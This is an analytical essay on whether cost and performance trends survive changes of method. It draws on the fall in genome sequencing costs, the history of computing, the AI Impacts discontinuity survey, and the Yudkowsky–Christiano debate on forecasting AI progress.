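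During the steep fall, companies quoted much lower costs than NHGRI did. Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010) reports that Illumina advertised a $10,000 genome on its new HiSeq 2000, and that Applied Biosystems, the maker of SOLiD, answered with $6,000, dropping to $3,000. Complete Genomics, which sold sequencing as a service, put its cost at under $1,000 a genome at thirtyfold coverage, counting only chemicals. NHGRI's estimate for October 2010 was $29,092.

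The company figures were not necessarily wrong. A quote for chemicals leaves out the technicians, the machine and the building, and a supplier's figure for a new instrument assumes it runs at full capacity. The centres' costs fell to roughly $10,000 in July 2011, within about a year of the article, but did not fall below $3,000 until July 2015. Wetterstrand and LoTempio also note that a company hired only to deliver data could charge less than the curve shows.

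Mixing the two kinds of figure distorts the trend more than any of NHGRI's own choices. The centres' cost per genome fell 246-fold from October 2007 to October 2010, but a chart that ended with Complete Genomics' $1,000 instead would show a fall of more than 7,000-fold. Front Line Genomics now reports an $80 genome from Ultima, whose machines supply the newest points on Carlson's price curve. Plotting that $80 straight after NHGRI's $525 would likewise make costs appear to collapse again, although part of the difference exists only because the two numbers count different things.

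### Re-sequencing and assembly

The product also changed. For data since January 2008, NHGRI's cost per genome is for *re-sequencing*, in which a laboratory matches the reads to the existing human reference. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that "The $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment." Assembling a genome from scratch would need more coverage.

Matching reads to a reference genome works well where a person's DNA resembles the reference and each stretch occurs only once. If a person has a long stretch that the reference lacks, the reads from it have nothing to match. Reads from repeated stretches can match several places, which causes the same ambiguity as in assembly.

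Alkan, Sajjadian and Eichler (2011), in *Limitations of next-generation genome sequence assembly*, measured what is missing from genomes assembled entirely from short reads without a reference. They compared two such genomes, which other researchers had assembled with the SOAP software from a Han Chinese and a Yoruban individual, with experimentally confirmed features of the genome. The assemblies were 16.2% shorter than the reference genome. They lacked 420 megabases of common repeats, 99.1% of the confirmed duplicated sequence, and more than 2,377 entire coding exons, the pieces of genes that specify proteins.

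Sanger assemblies also had gaps, so the fair comparison for short reads is with those assemblies rather than with a perfect genome. *The Diploid Genome Sequence of an Individual Human* describes one person's genome assembled from Sanger reads. The assembly contained 57.2% of known *segmental duplications*, which are stretches of more than 5,000 bases that occur at least twice in more than 90% identical form. Some of the missing duplications may be real differences between people, since at least a quarter of such regions vary in copy number. For short reads, *A vertebrate case study of the quality of assemblies* gives about 12% with SOAP and about 40% with ALLPATHS-LG, a better program that required specially prepared DNA. The studies did not all count duplications in the same way, so the order matters more than the exact percentages. Better software recovered a good part of the loss within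 a year or so, but short reads still did worse than Sanger's method on this measure.

Short reads made sequence data cheap, but they also could not fully detect the larger rearrangements of the genome. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand recall that by 2004 laboratories could detect large rearrangements with capillary machines and cloned DNA, though at a prohibitive cost. A researcher who wanted to study them therefore gained much less from the 2008 switch to short reads than the curve suggests.

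### What a complete genome costs now

Long reads have since made complete assembly affordable. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand say that an assembly that now costs about $20,000 would have cost about $1 million five years earlier at the same quality. At that rate, the cost halved about every 11 months, probably in years when NHGRI's curve was nearly flat.

In 2026 a research consortium announced the first complete human genome to include both parental copies of every chromosome. SEQanswers' *Consortium completes first full diploid human genome* reports that the work added more than 900 million missing bases. According to the announcement as reposted on therapytoronto.ca, Adam Phillippy, one of the scientists involved, said a result more complete and accurate than the Human Genome Project's now costs about $5,000. He called this a million-fold reduction from the project's $5 billion in today's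 dollars, but the $5 billion covers far more than sequencing one genome.

Some published costs are higher. *The Karnataka Individual Genome Project expands the human reference landscape* refers to chromosome-level assemblies for as little as tens of thousands of dollars. Others are far lower. PacBio's *How much does HiFi sequencing cost?* (2026) puts the cost of sequencing a human genome with long reads at twentyfold coverage at about $345, and *Benchmarking Framework to Catalyze Individual Human Genome Projects* finds that twelvefold HiFi coverage is enough for a high-quality assembly by the usual measures. But the $345 is the manufacturer's figure, and an assembly that scores well on those measures can still have gaps in the regions hardest to assemble.

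Part of the recent progress came from software. Assembling chromosomes from end to end used to require "ultra-long" reads of 100,000 bases or more, which need about 40 times as much DNA as ordinary nanopore reads. *Efficient near telomere-to-telomere assembly of Nanopore Simplex reads* (Cheng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that distinguishes recurring machine errors from true differences between the chromosome copies inherited from each parent. With ordinary reads from one or two disposable sequencing cartridges per person, it completed between 9 and 22 of a person's 46 chromosomes from end to end. Some of the team work for the company that makes the machines, though the comparisons with a rival program look fair enough. An advance like this can make a complete genome much cheaper without changing a curve like NHGRI's, which excludes the cost of assembly.

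### How much of the 2008 break survives

The table applies the corrections to the fall in cost between October 2007 and October 2011. The $10,000 for analysis is the invented figure used above. The hundredfold coverage is also an assumption, set deliberately high to allow for assembling a genome from short reads without a reference.

| Version of the cost | Fall, Oct 2007 – Oct 2011 | Halving time |
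|---|---|---|
| Per genome, as published | 923-fold | 4.9 months |
| Per megabase, ignoring coverage | about 4,600-fold | 3.9 months |
| Per genome, adjusted for inflation | about 980-fold | 4.8 months |
| Per genome, plus $10,000 for analysis | about 400-fold | 5.5 months |
| Per genome, at hundredfold coverage from 2008 | about 280-fold | 5.9 months |
| Analysis and hundredfold coverage together | about 200-fold | 6.3 months |

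If the cost had kept halving every 20 months, as it did with Sanger sequencing, it would have fallen only about fivefold in those four years. Even the slowest decline in the table is about three times as fast.

A one-time change in assumed coverage multiplies every later cost by the same number, which moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. It can create or hide a one-time jump or drop in cost, but it can't produce four years of faster decline. The assumed coverage stayed the same from April 2008 onwards, and the cost per genome still halved every 5.6 months until October 2011. Reads also grew longer during those years, so the product improved as it got cheaper.

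The size of the initial drop depends more on the coverage assumed. The cost of a genome fell 5.3-fold between October 2007 and April 2008, but at hundredfold coverage it would have fallen only 1.6-fold. Although the switch of 2008 made data cheaper, anyone who needed the duplicated regions can't use the table, because no amount of short-read coverage would have supplied most of them.

### The problem of invariant units

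Farmer and Lafond describe finding invariant units, measures of output that mean the same thing throughout a series, as a problem found everywhere in technological forecasting. Electricity is one of their favourable cases because the kilowatt-hour stays the same over time. But that unit doesn't capture the intermittency of solar power, or the improvements that made coal and nuclear power cleaner and safer and added to their cost. Television sets are an unfavourable case because their quality has improved enormously, and the price of a set doesn't reflect most of that progress. A few of their series also record prices instead of costs.

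They keep the flawed series anyway, because correcting them all would take too much work and discarding every doubtful one would leave very little data. They argue that bad units add noise, so better data should make forecasts more accurate. When they dropped a random half of the technologies, the growth of forecast errors over time kept the same shape. This seems a sound reply for a large collection of technologies. It is less convincing for a single technology that is changing its method, because the unit may change on the date the forecaster cares about, and by more than ordinary noise. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they replace a benchmark that models have mastered with a harder one.

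Whether the old trend in sequencing costs held depends on the unit. NHGRI estimated that a second reference genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003. If a comparable or better one costs $5,000 in 2026, the cost has halved about every 21 months, the same rate as in the 1990s. Extending the 1990s trend for a complete genome would therefore have given a nearly correct forecast, while extending the Sanger trend for NHGRI's measure gave one that was wrong by a factor of 168 within four years. The match for complete genomes could be luck, since it rests on two round numbers 23 years apart. The cost also fell unevenly between those dates. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand report that it fell from $1 million to $20,000 in five years, a drop that would have taken about ten years at a steady 21 months per halving.

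## The view that trends carry on through changes of method

People who expect trends to outlast methods think a trend belongs to a task, such as computing or reading DNA, more than to any one method, and that a forecaster can therefore extend the trend without knowing which method comes next. They would not be surprised that the cost of a complete human genome has fallen as fast since 2003 as it did in the 1990s.

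### Kurzweil and the five methods of computing

The best-known case for this view is Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. They used five successive methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, but the improvement runs through all five. Kurzweil argues that each method follows an S-curve and the next takes over as the old one nears its limits, so computing speed per dollar keeps rising exponentially. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

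He also claims that the rate of improvement rises. On his chart, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. A small model explains why. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. More knowledge makes better computers, and better computers help people to produce more knowledge:

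V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, then dW/dt = c₁c₂NW, and the growth rate c₁c₂N rises over time, which produces a "double" exponential.

This model does not represent the method in use. Knowledge gained from relays counts in full towards vacuum tubes and transistors, and each unit of knowledge yields the same computing power whatever the machine. The model therefore assumes that trends continue through changes of method, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from the data.

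The data since 2001 support Kurzweil's claim that computing power per dollar grows exponentially, but not his claim that the growth accelerates. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling every 16 months or so. The formula in his 2001 essay implies growth of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, likewise find that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly but that the fall has slowed since the mid-2010s. Their estimate includes new types of chip and cloud computing, so it covers the kind of substitution that Kurzweil had in mind. A doubling every 16 months, through years in which he expected Moore's law to run out, still supports the simpler claim of exponential growth.

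### The break of 1945

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected a much larger sample, 253 devices ranging from pencil and paper to microprocessors. He measured their speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. The cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

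Nordhaus had to chain several measures together, because early machines could only add and later ones ran chess programs and physics simulations. To check the chain, he had a modern personal computer do old-fashioned arithmetic, 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the chained index. The unit of output has evidently stayed much more stable in computing than in sequencing.

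The table gives his estimates of how fast the cost fell in each period, as yearly logarithmic declines, with the halving times they imply.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Halving time | Main machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century | Mechanical and electromechanical calculators |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 18 months | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 20 months | Vacuum tubes, then transistors |
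| 1965–75 | 36% | 23 months | Transistors, first microprocessors |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 39 months | Microprocessors |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 11 months | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months | Microprocessors |

The switch from vacuum tubes to transistors, around 1960, is the best evidence in this table for Kurzweil's view, because the rate of cost decline hardly changed. But the rate rose sharply with the switch from calculators to electronic computers. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the most likely date of the break at 1944, and before then the cost was falling so slowly that the rate is indistinguishable from zero. He finds an improvement of perhaps tenfold between the skilled clerk and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. As late as 1946, in a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan.

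The second large acceleration came in 1985, without a change of method. Nordhaus points out that the gains in the last three decades of his series came from a single technology, stored programs running on microprocessors descended from a 1971 Intel chip. The slope of computing's trend therefore changed greatly with one change of method, barely changed with another, and also changed within a single method.

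### Following the function instead of the device

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for the same regularity outside computing. They track a function, such as storing, transporting or transforming information or energy, by measuring how well the best devices of each period perform it. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008) assembles more than a century of data for each energy function, as their earlier work had done for information. Information technology improved by 19 to 37% a year and energy technology by 3 to 13%. Koh and Magee report "the absence of capability discontinuities" even where one technology displaced another on a large scale, and no clear sign of saturation.

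Wireless speed and energy transport are exceptions, because their rates of improvement rose sharply when the method changed. *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* (Amaya and Magee, 2008) applied the same approach to radio. The amount of data that engineers could fit into a given slice of spectrum grew by about 15% a year for a century, but the speed of wireless transmission grew by about 5% a year until 1979 and by about 51% a year afterwards, when cellular networks arrived. In the late nineteenth century, the growth rate for energy transport had risen from 1.2% a year with mechanical systems to 11% with electrical ones. In both cases the new method started from roughly the old level, so whether the change counts as a discontinuity depends on whether the word means a jump in performance or a change in its growth rate. Amaya and Magee write that individual breakthroughs blend into a continuous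 curve when viewed over a century or more.

That gives a forecaster little reassurance. Extending the old trend in wireless speed for 30 years from 1979 would have predicted a fivefold improvement, while the later rate gives nearly five million-fold. Koh and Magee's finding is good evidence that jumps in level are rare, but weaker evidence that the slope persists, which a forecast made by extending a line relies on.

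### Why a new method might stay on the old line

New methods usually start out worse than the ones they replace, which is one reason to expect trends to continue when methods change. The MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips, dates from 1959 and was at first slower and less reliable than the type it eventually replaced. Engineers took decades to exploit its advantages, above all that it could be made very small. Buyers with different uses switch at different times, as the new method becomes good enough for them, so the average cost changes gradually.

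The amount spent on research seems to matter less than this view suggests. The view holds that investment also helps trends carry on, because as a method slows, its makers and their rivals have more to gain from a successor and so invest more. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, compares three industries that each spent $125 million to $150 million on research in 1965. By 2004 drug makers were spending $51 billion a year, chip makers $28 billion and turbine makers $9 billion. Over those years chips improved about ten-million-fold, turbines about tenfold and drugs less than a hundredfold. Magee thinks spending rises mainly as a result of progress, because better products bring in more revenue.

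Shared targets could also keep an industry on its trend line. Chip makers and their suppliers planned around Moore's law, so each firm knew what the others would need and when, and many people conclude that the prediction was self-fulfilling. Magee disagrees, counting more than 40 other long-run exponential trends, with rates from about 1% to 45% a year, that nobody had predicted. Moore's law also continued an earlier trend in computing, which had already improved by about seven orders of magnitude. Exponential trends in general therefore don't need shared targets to explain them, though such targets may still have made one trend smoother.

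Magee gives another argument against expecting a trend to flatten. An S-curve fitted to Moore's original data levels off below 10,000 components per chip, but chips had about a billion by 2008.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more general reason in discussions about AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, published in late 2021. Yudkowsky expects progress to be much more abrupt. Christiano argued that if many capable people are already trying to improve some measure, they will have found most of the cheap improvements, and those that remain will be small or expensive. A sudden jump needs a large, affordable improvement that all of them missed. If he is right, jumps should occur mostly in measures that few people were working on, or when a machine does something for the first time, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did.

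Printing became one of the contested examples. People sympathetic to Christiano accepted that the press had caused a real jump, and explained it by the neglect of research into better copying methods. When the press appeared, scribes were producing something like 50,000 manuscripts a year, which took about 25,000 person-years of work. Almost all that work went into copying, and presumably very little into improving the method.

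That explanation is plausible, but it is easy to reach after the fact, because a large improvement always makes it look as though people had not been trying hard before. The argument can guide a forecast only if the forecaster measures effort beforehand and separates the effort to improve the process from the effort to run it.

### The same reasons applied to sequencing

Sequencing meets Christiano's condition only in part. The centres worked hard to make Sanger sequencing cheaper, but, as with the scribes, much less effort went into finding a replacement, especially from private investors. The result was a jump, with the cost of a genome falling as much in the year to October 2008 as it would have in seven years at the Sanger rate. A defender of Christiano's view can fairly say that sequencing was a small field. That would also have given a forecaster in 2004 a reason to allow for a jump,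 but no way to tell when it would come or how big it would be.

New sequencing machines started out worse, with much shorter reads, but the cost curve reflects that only through the higher coverage it assumes. The new machines were already far cheaper per base by the time they entered NHGRI's series. A poor start limits only the jump when the new method overtakes the old one. How quickly costs fall after that depends on what the new method allows, and manufacturers could keep packing DNA fragments more densely for years.

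The record better fits the idea that money moves to a successor. NHGRI funded the search for a replacement while progress in Sanger's method was slowing, though this was public money. After the later slowdown, no new method had returned the cost of a genome to its earlier trend by 2022. Researchers were instead paying for long reads, which serve a different purpose.

The $1,000 genome was also the closest sequencing came to having a shared target. A 2010 article in Physics Today reported a speaker's prediction that the field would reach it within a couple of years. NHGRI's estimate didn't reach $1,000 until 2019, and it stopped falling soon afterwards. Moore's law may differ because it specifies a rate of improvement, so meeting one target sets the next, whereas $1,000 is a fixed level that leaves the industry without a next target once it is reached. One case can't establish this explanation.

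### What Kurzweil said about sequencing

Sequencing is one of Kurzweil's own examples. In the 2001 essay he recalls critics who said that the Human Genome Project would take thousands of years at the speed laboratories could work when it started. He says it finished slightly ahead of schedule, though in 2001 it had finished only a draft. The critics had made the mistake he warns against, extending a straight line on an ordinary chart. But laboratories used Sanger's chemistry throughout the project, so the example shows a trend continuing through better machines and does not test a change of the main method.

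Kurzweil (2006) told an audience that he could give a figure for the cost of sequencing a base pair in 2012 and that it was "likely to be correct". He compared technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the behaviour of trillions together is very predictable. In the same way, he argued, thousands of unpredictable projects add up to a smooth trend.

His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a halving time of 1.9 years for sequencing costs, close to the 20 months of the Sanger years. At that rate, starting from NHGRI's figure for October 2007, a genome would have cost $1.4 million in April 2012. That starting point is later than the talk, which makes the forecast easier. A genome actually cost $5,901, about 235 times less. The cost per megabase, which is closer to what Kurzweil was talking about, was nearly 1,200 times lower than it would have been at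 the same rate.

After 2011 the halving time grew to four or five years, whereas accelerating returns would predict that it keeps shrinking. This weakens a reply his admirers could make, that his error supports his theory because progress was even faster than he expected.

The comparison with a gas also fails for sequencing. A gas is predictable because no single molecule matters much. The cost of sequencing came to depend on a few machines and largely on one company, so a single product could move the whole curve. Computing has had many more firms and products, which may be one reason its record looks smoother.

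### The long-run average

Defenders of the view reasonably answer much of this by saying that fast and slow periods can cancel out, and that the average over decades is what matters. The website Human Progress describes the 2008 switch as a "punctuation" in an exponential process. Kurzweil's 2024 book reports that the cost of sequencing a genome has fallen by 99.997% since 2005, which is a halving about every 14 months, the same as the average over NHGRI's whole series.

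But a forecaster knows only the average up to the date of the forecast. The table shows that average at three dates, calculated from the first figure in NHGRI's series and the latest one then available, and the cost each average implied for May 2022. The actual cost that month was $525.

| Date of forecast | Average halving time so far | Forecast for May 2022 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 20 months | about $14,000 | 27 times too high |
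| October 2011 | 9 months | about 40 cents | 1,300 times too low |
| October 2014 | 11 months | about $20 | 26 times too low |

The 14-month average that looks orderly in 2022 would not have helped at any of these dates. It combines six years of Sanger sequencing, one collapse in cost and one long slowdown, and the next twenty years may not contain the same mixture. An average over many changes of method would be more reliable, but this series includes only one change.

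The average rate at which computing costs have fallen since 1945 is steadier. If we recalculate it at the end of each decade from Nordhaus's rates, the halving time since 1945 always lies between 18 and 23 months. But costs fell much faster in the two decades after 1985, so a forecaster who extended the average that year would have expected costs in 2005 about 500 times higher than they turned out to be. The long-run average is a reasonable guide to whether computing will be vastly cheaper in 50 years, but it can be badly wrong over ten or twenty years, even in the technology that suits it best.

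### Choosing the start date and the devices

The average also depends on where the line begins. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing fell by 19% a year from 1850, halving every three and a half years, and by about 45% a year from 1945, halving every year and a half. The chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book starts in 1939 and shows a roughly straight line. He sensibly explains that programmable computers are easier to compare with one another than with earlier machines, and he adds in a note that approximate figures for electromechanical devices take the trend back to the 1880s. But 1939 is only five years before the break in Nordhaus's data, so the chart leaves out almost all of the period in which, on Nordhaus's figures, costs were hardly falling.

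The trend also depends on which machines are chosen. Kurzweil's doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 is about a 10,000-fold improvement, while Nordhaus's rates imply about twelvefold over the same years. Nordhaus warns that figures from before 1945 may contain large errors, and that estimates for the same early machine differ by as much as a factor of three, but an error of that size can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Kurzweil chose famous machines, which tend to be famous because they were far ahead of their time.

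By 2024 Kurzweil was plotting the "best achieved" value for each date, which is a clearer rule. Amaya and Magee do much the same. But a curve of record values can never get worse, so it hides the stalls and reversals that ordinary users experience. NHGRI's figures are averages over the centres' actual work, and they rose on several occasions.

The estimated rate at which sequencing costs fall can depend heavily on the choice of end points. The Human Progress article calculates a fall of 6.5% a month, or a halving about every ten months, from $1 billion in the first years of the century to $100 twenty years later. The $1 billion is a round figure for the first genome, and the $100 was a price a Chinese company hoped to reach. NHGRI's estimates for 2003 and 2022 give a halving about every 14 months.

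The shape of the curve is also a choice. AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, compared progress in radio with a double-exponential curve, and some people who shared Christiano's general view doubted that they would have picked that form before seeing the data. A flexible enough curve will make almost any history look continuous. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is less flexible, but Farmer and Lafond note that the long computing series curve upwards on such a chart, and suggest that an exponential may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

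## The view that changes of method break trends

People who expect breaks think a trend line only summarises whatever was producing the improvement at the time. If a new method replaces those causes, costs may or may not stay near the old line, and the line can't be used to predict which. On this view, Kurzweil's sequencing forecast failed because he treated the 20-month halving time as a property of sequencing, when it depended on Sanger machines and the people refining them.

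### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues against using graphs of computing power to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. The essay consists of conversations, most of them imaginary, with people who had tried to do this.

One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, projected in 1988 that by about 2010 supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations a second, which he estimated was enough to match a human brain. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky explains that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power an AI needs given that knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first but nothing for the other two, so his forecast failed even though the trend held.

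After a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil how Moore's law could stay on the same trend line for decades after machines had matched human intelligence, since machines that think thousands of times faster than people should design better chips much sooner. Kurzweil answered that this faster research was what would keep Moore's law on track. Yudkowsky thought this had the explanation backwards, because human thinking produces Moore's law and there is no reason to expect the same trend once something else does the thinking.

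The last conversation concerns a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for the funder Open Philanthropy, which gave 2050 as its median date for human-level AI. Cotra allowed for better methods by assuming that the computing power needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that a new method uses computing power in a different way, rather than simply doing the old job with less of it.

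Yudkowsky tests the assumption by applying it to the past. At Cotra's rate, methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher limited to the methods of 2006 should be able to match any AI system of 2021 with 50 times its computing power. Yudkowsky thinks this is plainly false. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting far more computing power into one. If he is right, no amount of computing power would have made the old methods work, and a halving time can't describe the change.

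The change in sequencing was less extreme, since Sanger's method could always produce a genome at some price. But the new machines did change how the money was spent. A Sanger read cost about 20 cents in 2007, and each one needed its own reaction. A genome cost $7,743 in October 2011, which at the 2007 Sanger price would have bought about 39,000 reads, a thousandth of the number needed.

Looking at causes also worked better than extending the Sanger trend. The participants in NHGRI's 2002 workshop knew where the money went in a Sanger laboratory, and their guesses about how long refinements would last and how far costs could fall came much closer to what happened. Yudkowsky allows for such cases, since he thinks a few people at the leading edge of a field can sometimes see a change coming a few years ahead. The workshop participants may also have had an advantage because NHGRI went on to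 fund the technology they were discussing.

### Where the argument is weak

Yudkowsky offers no rate or date in place of the ones he rejects. He expects knowledge to accumulate and future methods to need less computing power than today's as a result, but says he has little ability to time the next change. His imaginary opponents reply that the same reasoning in 1988 would have wrongly put human-level AI before 2010. He concedes the criticism has some weight.

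His reasoning also predicts the direction of a break better than its size. A new method will usually be cheaper than the old one, or nobody would adopt it, but costs may or may not fall faster afterwards than they did before. In sequencing they fell faster at first, halving every five months, but within four years they were no longer falling faster than before and halved only every four years.

Events since 2021 have given Yudkowsky's view mixed support. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from the first half of 2026, reports that no change of method on the scale he expected had yet come. The scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute, had mostly held, although in 2021 Yudkowsky had suspected that simply enlarging the GPT design would bring little beyond the level he imagined for GPT-4. Cotra's date still looked about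 twenty years too late, mainly because she had underestimated how fast training was becoming more efficient. She seems to have misjudged the rate of progress within deep learning, without any new method.

The same post identifies two "kinks" in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. It sets the first aside because Cotra's forecast already allowed for it, and describes the second as too small to be the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. The second might matter more to a forecaster, because forecasters extend a trend's slope and a kink changes it.

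### Steps and waits

Some of the best evidence against smooth curves comes from marketing research. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracks the yearly performance of 26 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. Each technology's performance is that of the best product on sale, judged by the feature that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps. The method follows a 2005 study by Sood and Gerard Tellis.

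The Step And Wait model assumes that a technology's performance stays flat for a while, jumps, and stays flat again. One half of the model estimates the size of the next step, and the other half estimates the wait before it. Both estimates combine the technology's own history with the histories of other technologies in the group, so a technology with few recorded steps gets a forecast close to the group's average. The estimated waits run from just over a year for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs.

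Sood and colleagues then hid the last five years of data for 25 of the technologies and had each model forecast them. On a logarithmic scale, the median error was 0.45 for an exponential trend, 0.27 for an S-curve and 0.20 for Step And Wait. Adding information such as a technology's age and its number of rivals cut the error to 0.13 for Step And Wait and 0.30 for the exponential.

The most surprising result is that a model assuming no change at all had an error of 0.24. Over five years, this flat line predicted a typical technology better than either an exponential or an S-curve, and most of the advantage of Step And Wait came from not extending the trend. This result matters for anyone forecasting a single method a few years ahead.

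It is weaker evidence about envelope curves, which combine several methods. A chart of the best monitor of any type improves whenever any one type does, so it has shorter flat stretches. The flat stretches also come partly from counting only released products. If makers released nothing better in a given year, performance counts as unchanged, even if their laboratory results were improving steadily.

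A method that takes the lead can also lose it again. LCD monitors first overtook the older CRT type in 1996, fell behind for a few years and then took a decisive lead in 2001. Sood and Tellis describe a longer reversal in lighting, where gas-discharge lamps stagnated, lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps and regained it after almost 20 years. A forecaster who extends the leading method's trend and assumes a single takeover can easily predict the wrong leader.

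The NHGRI series looks most like steps and waits after 2011, when two long flat periods each ended in a sudden drop. From 2008 to 2011, costs fell too continuously to fit that pattern. Sood and colleagues also found that the more technologies compete in a market, the smaller and rarer each one's improvements are. But sequencing costs fell fastest when three new kinds of machine were competing, and stalled around the time two of them dropped out.

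### The AI Impacts survey

The largest search for abrupt progress is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) summarises the results.

The survey measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early it came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least 10 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls one "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

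By this measure, 63 events caused discontinuities of at least ten years. Ten of them caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
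| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

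Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a new method breaking a trend. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The improvement came from a different source of energy, so no one could have predicted its size from the earlier trend.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show both a jump and a change of slope. The highest temperature at which any of them worked had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 the record went from more than 30 degrees above absolute zero to more than 90, a gain of nearly 60 degrees that would have taken about 140 years at the old rate. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times as fast as before.

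In other cases the new method had been improving for years before it affected the trend. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the fastest liners a few years later. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships. Grace thinks someone watching rockets could likewise have foreseen the jump of 1957, because rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes and would eventually have enough range.

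The 454 sequencing machine was on sale from 2005, but NHGRI's cost figures did not include it until January 2008. A forecaster who had tracked the new machines separately would have had up to two years' warning that they could overtake Sanger's method.

### How far to trust the survey

AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends it studied. It looked for cases that seemed likely to be abrupt, so this share is a rough upper bound for technology in general. The bound is only rough because the group studied some trends for short periods and may have missed jumps.

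During the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, one participant used a rougher but less selective method and read the histories of 50 technologies chosen more or less at random. A big discontinuity seemed plausible in 12 of them, or 24%. That figure rests on one person's impressions rather than measured trends, but it suggests that selection does not fully explain the discontinuities people find.

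Thin early data can also create apparent jumps. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be over a thousand years ahead of their trend, but AI Impacts suspects it doesn't know about the machines in between. Its book-production series has only one point every 50 or 100 years, so ordinary noise can put a point a century ahead of the trend.

The result also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve heading towards infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship is only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

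The label "robust" is Grace's own judgement. She expects errors in the details but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. Because so many of the classifications depend on judgement, the survey is stronger evidence that large jumps happen than it is for any exact frequency.

### Sequencing measured the same way

The survey's completed cases do not include sequencing, but its measure of discontinuity is easy to apply to the NHGRI figures. From September 2001 to October 2007, the natural logarithm of the cost of a genome fell by 0.426 a year. Dividing any later fall in the logarithm by 0.426 converts it to years of progress at the Sanger rate, and subtracting the time that passed gives the discontinuity in years.

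| Interval | Progress per genome, in years | Discontinuity per genome | Discontinuity per megabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2007 – Jan 2008 | 2.0 | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
| Jan 2008 – Apr 2008 | 1.9 | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Oct 2007 – Oct 2008 | 7.1 | 6.1 years | 9.9 years |
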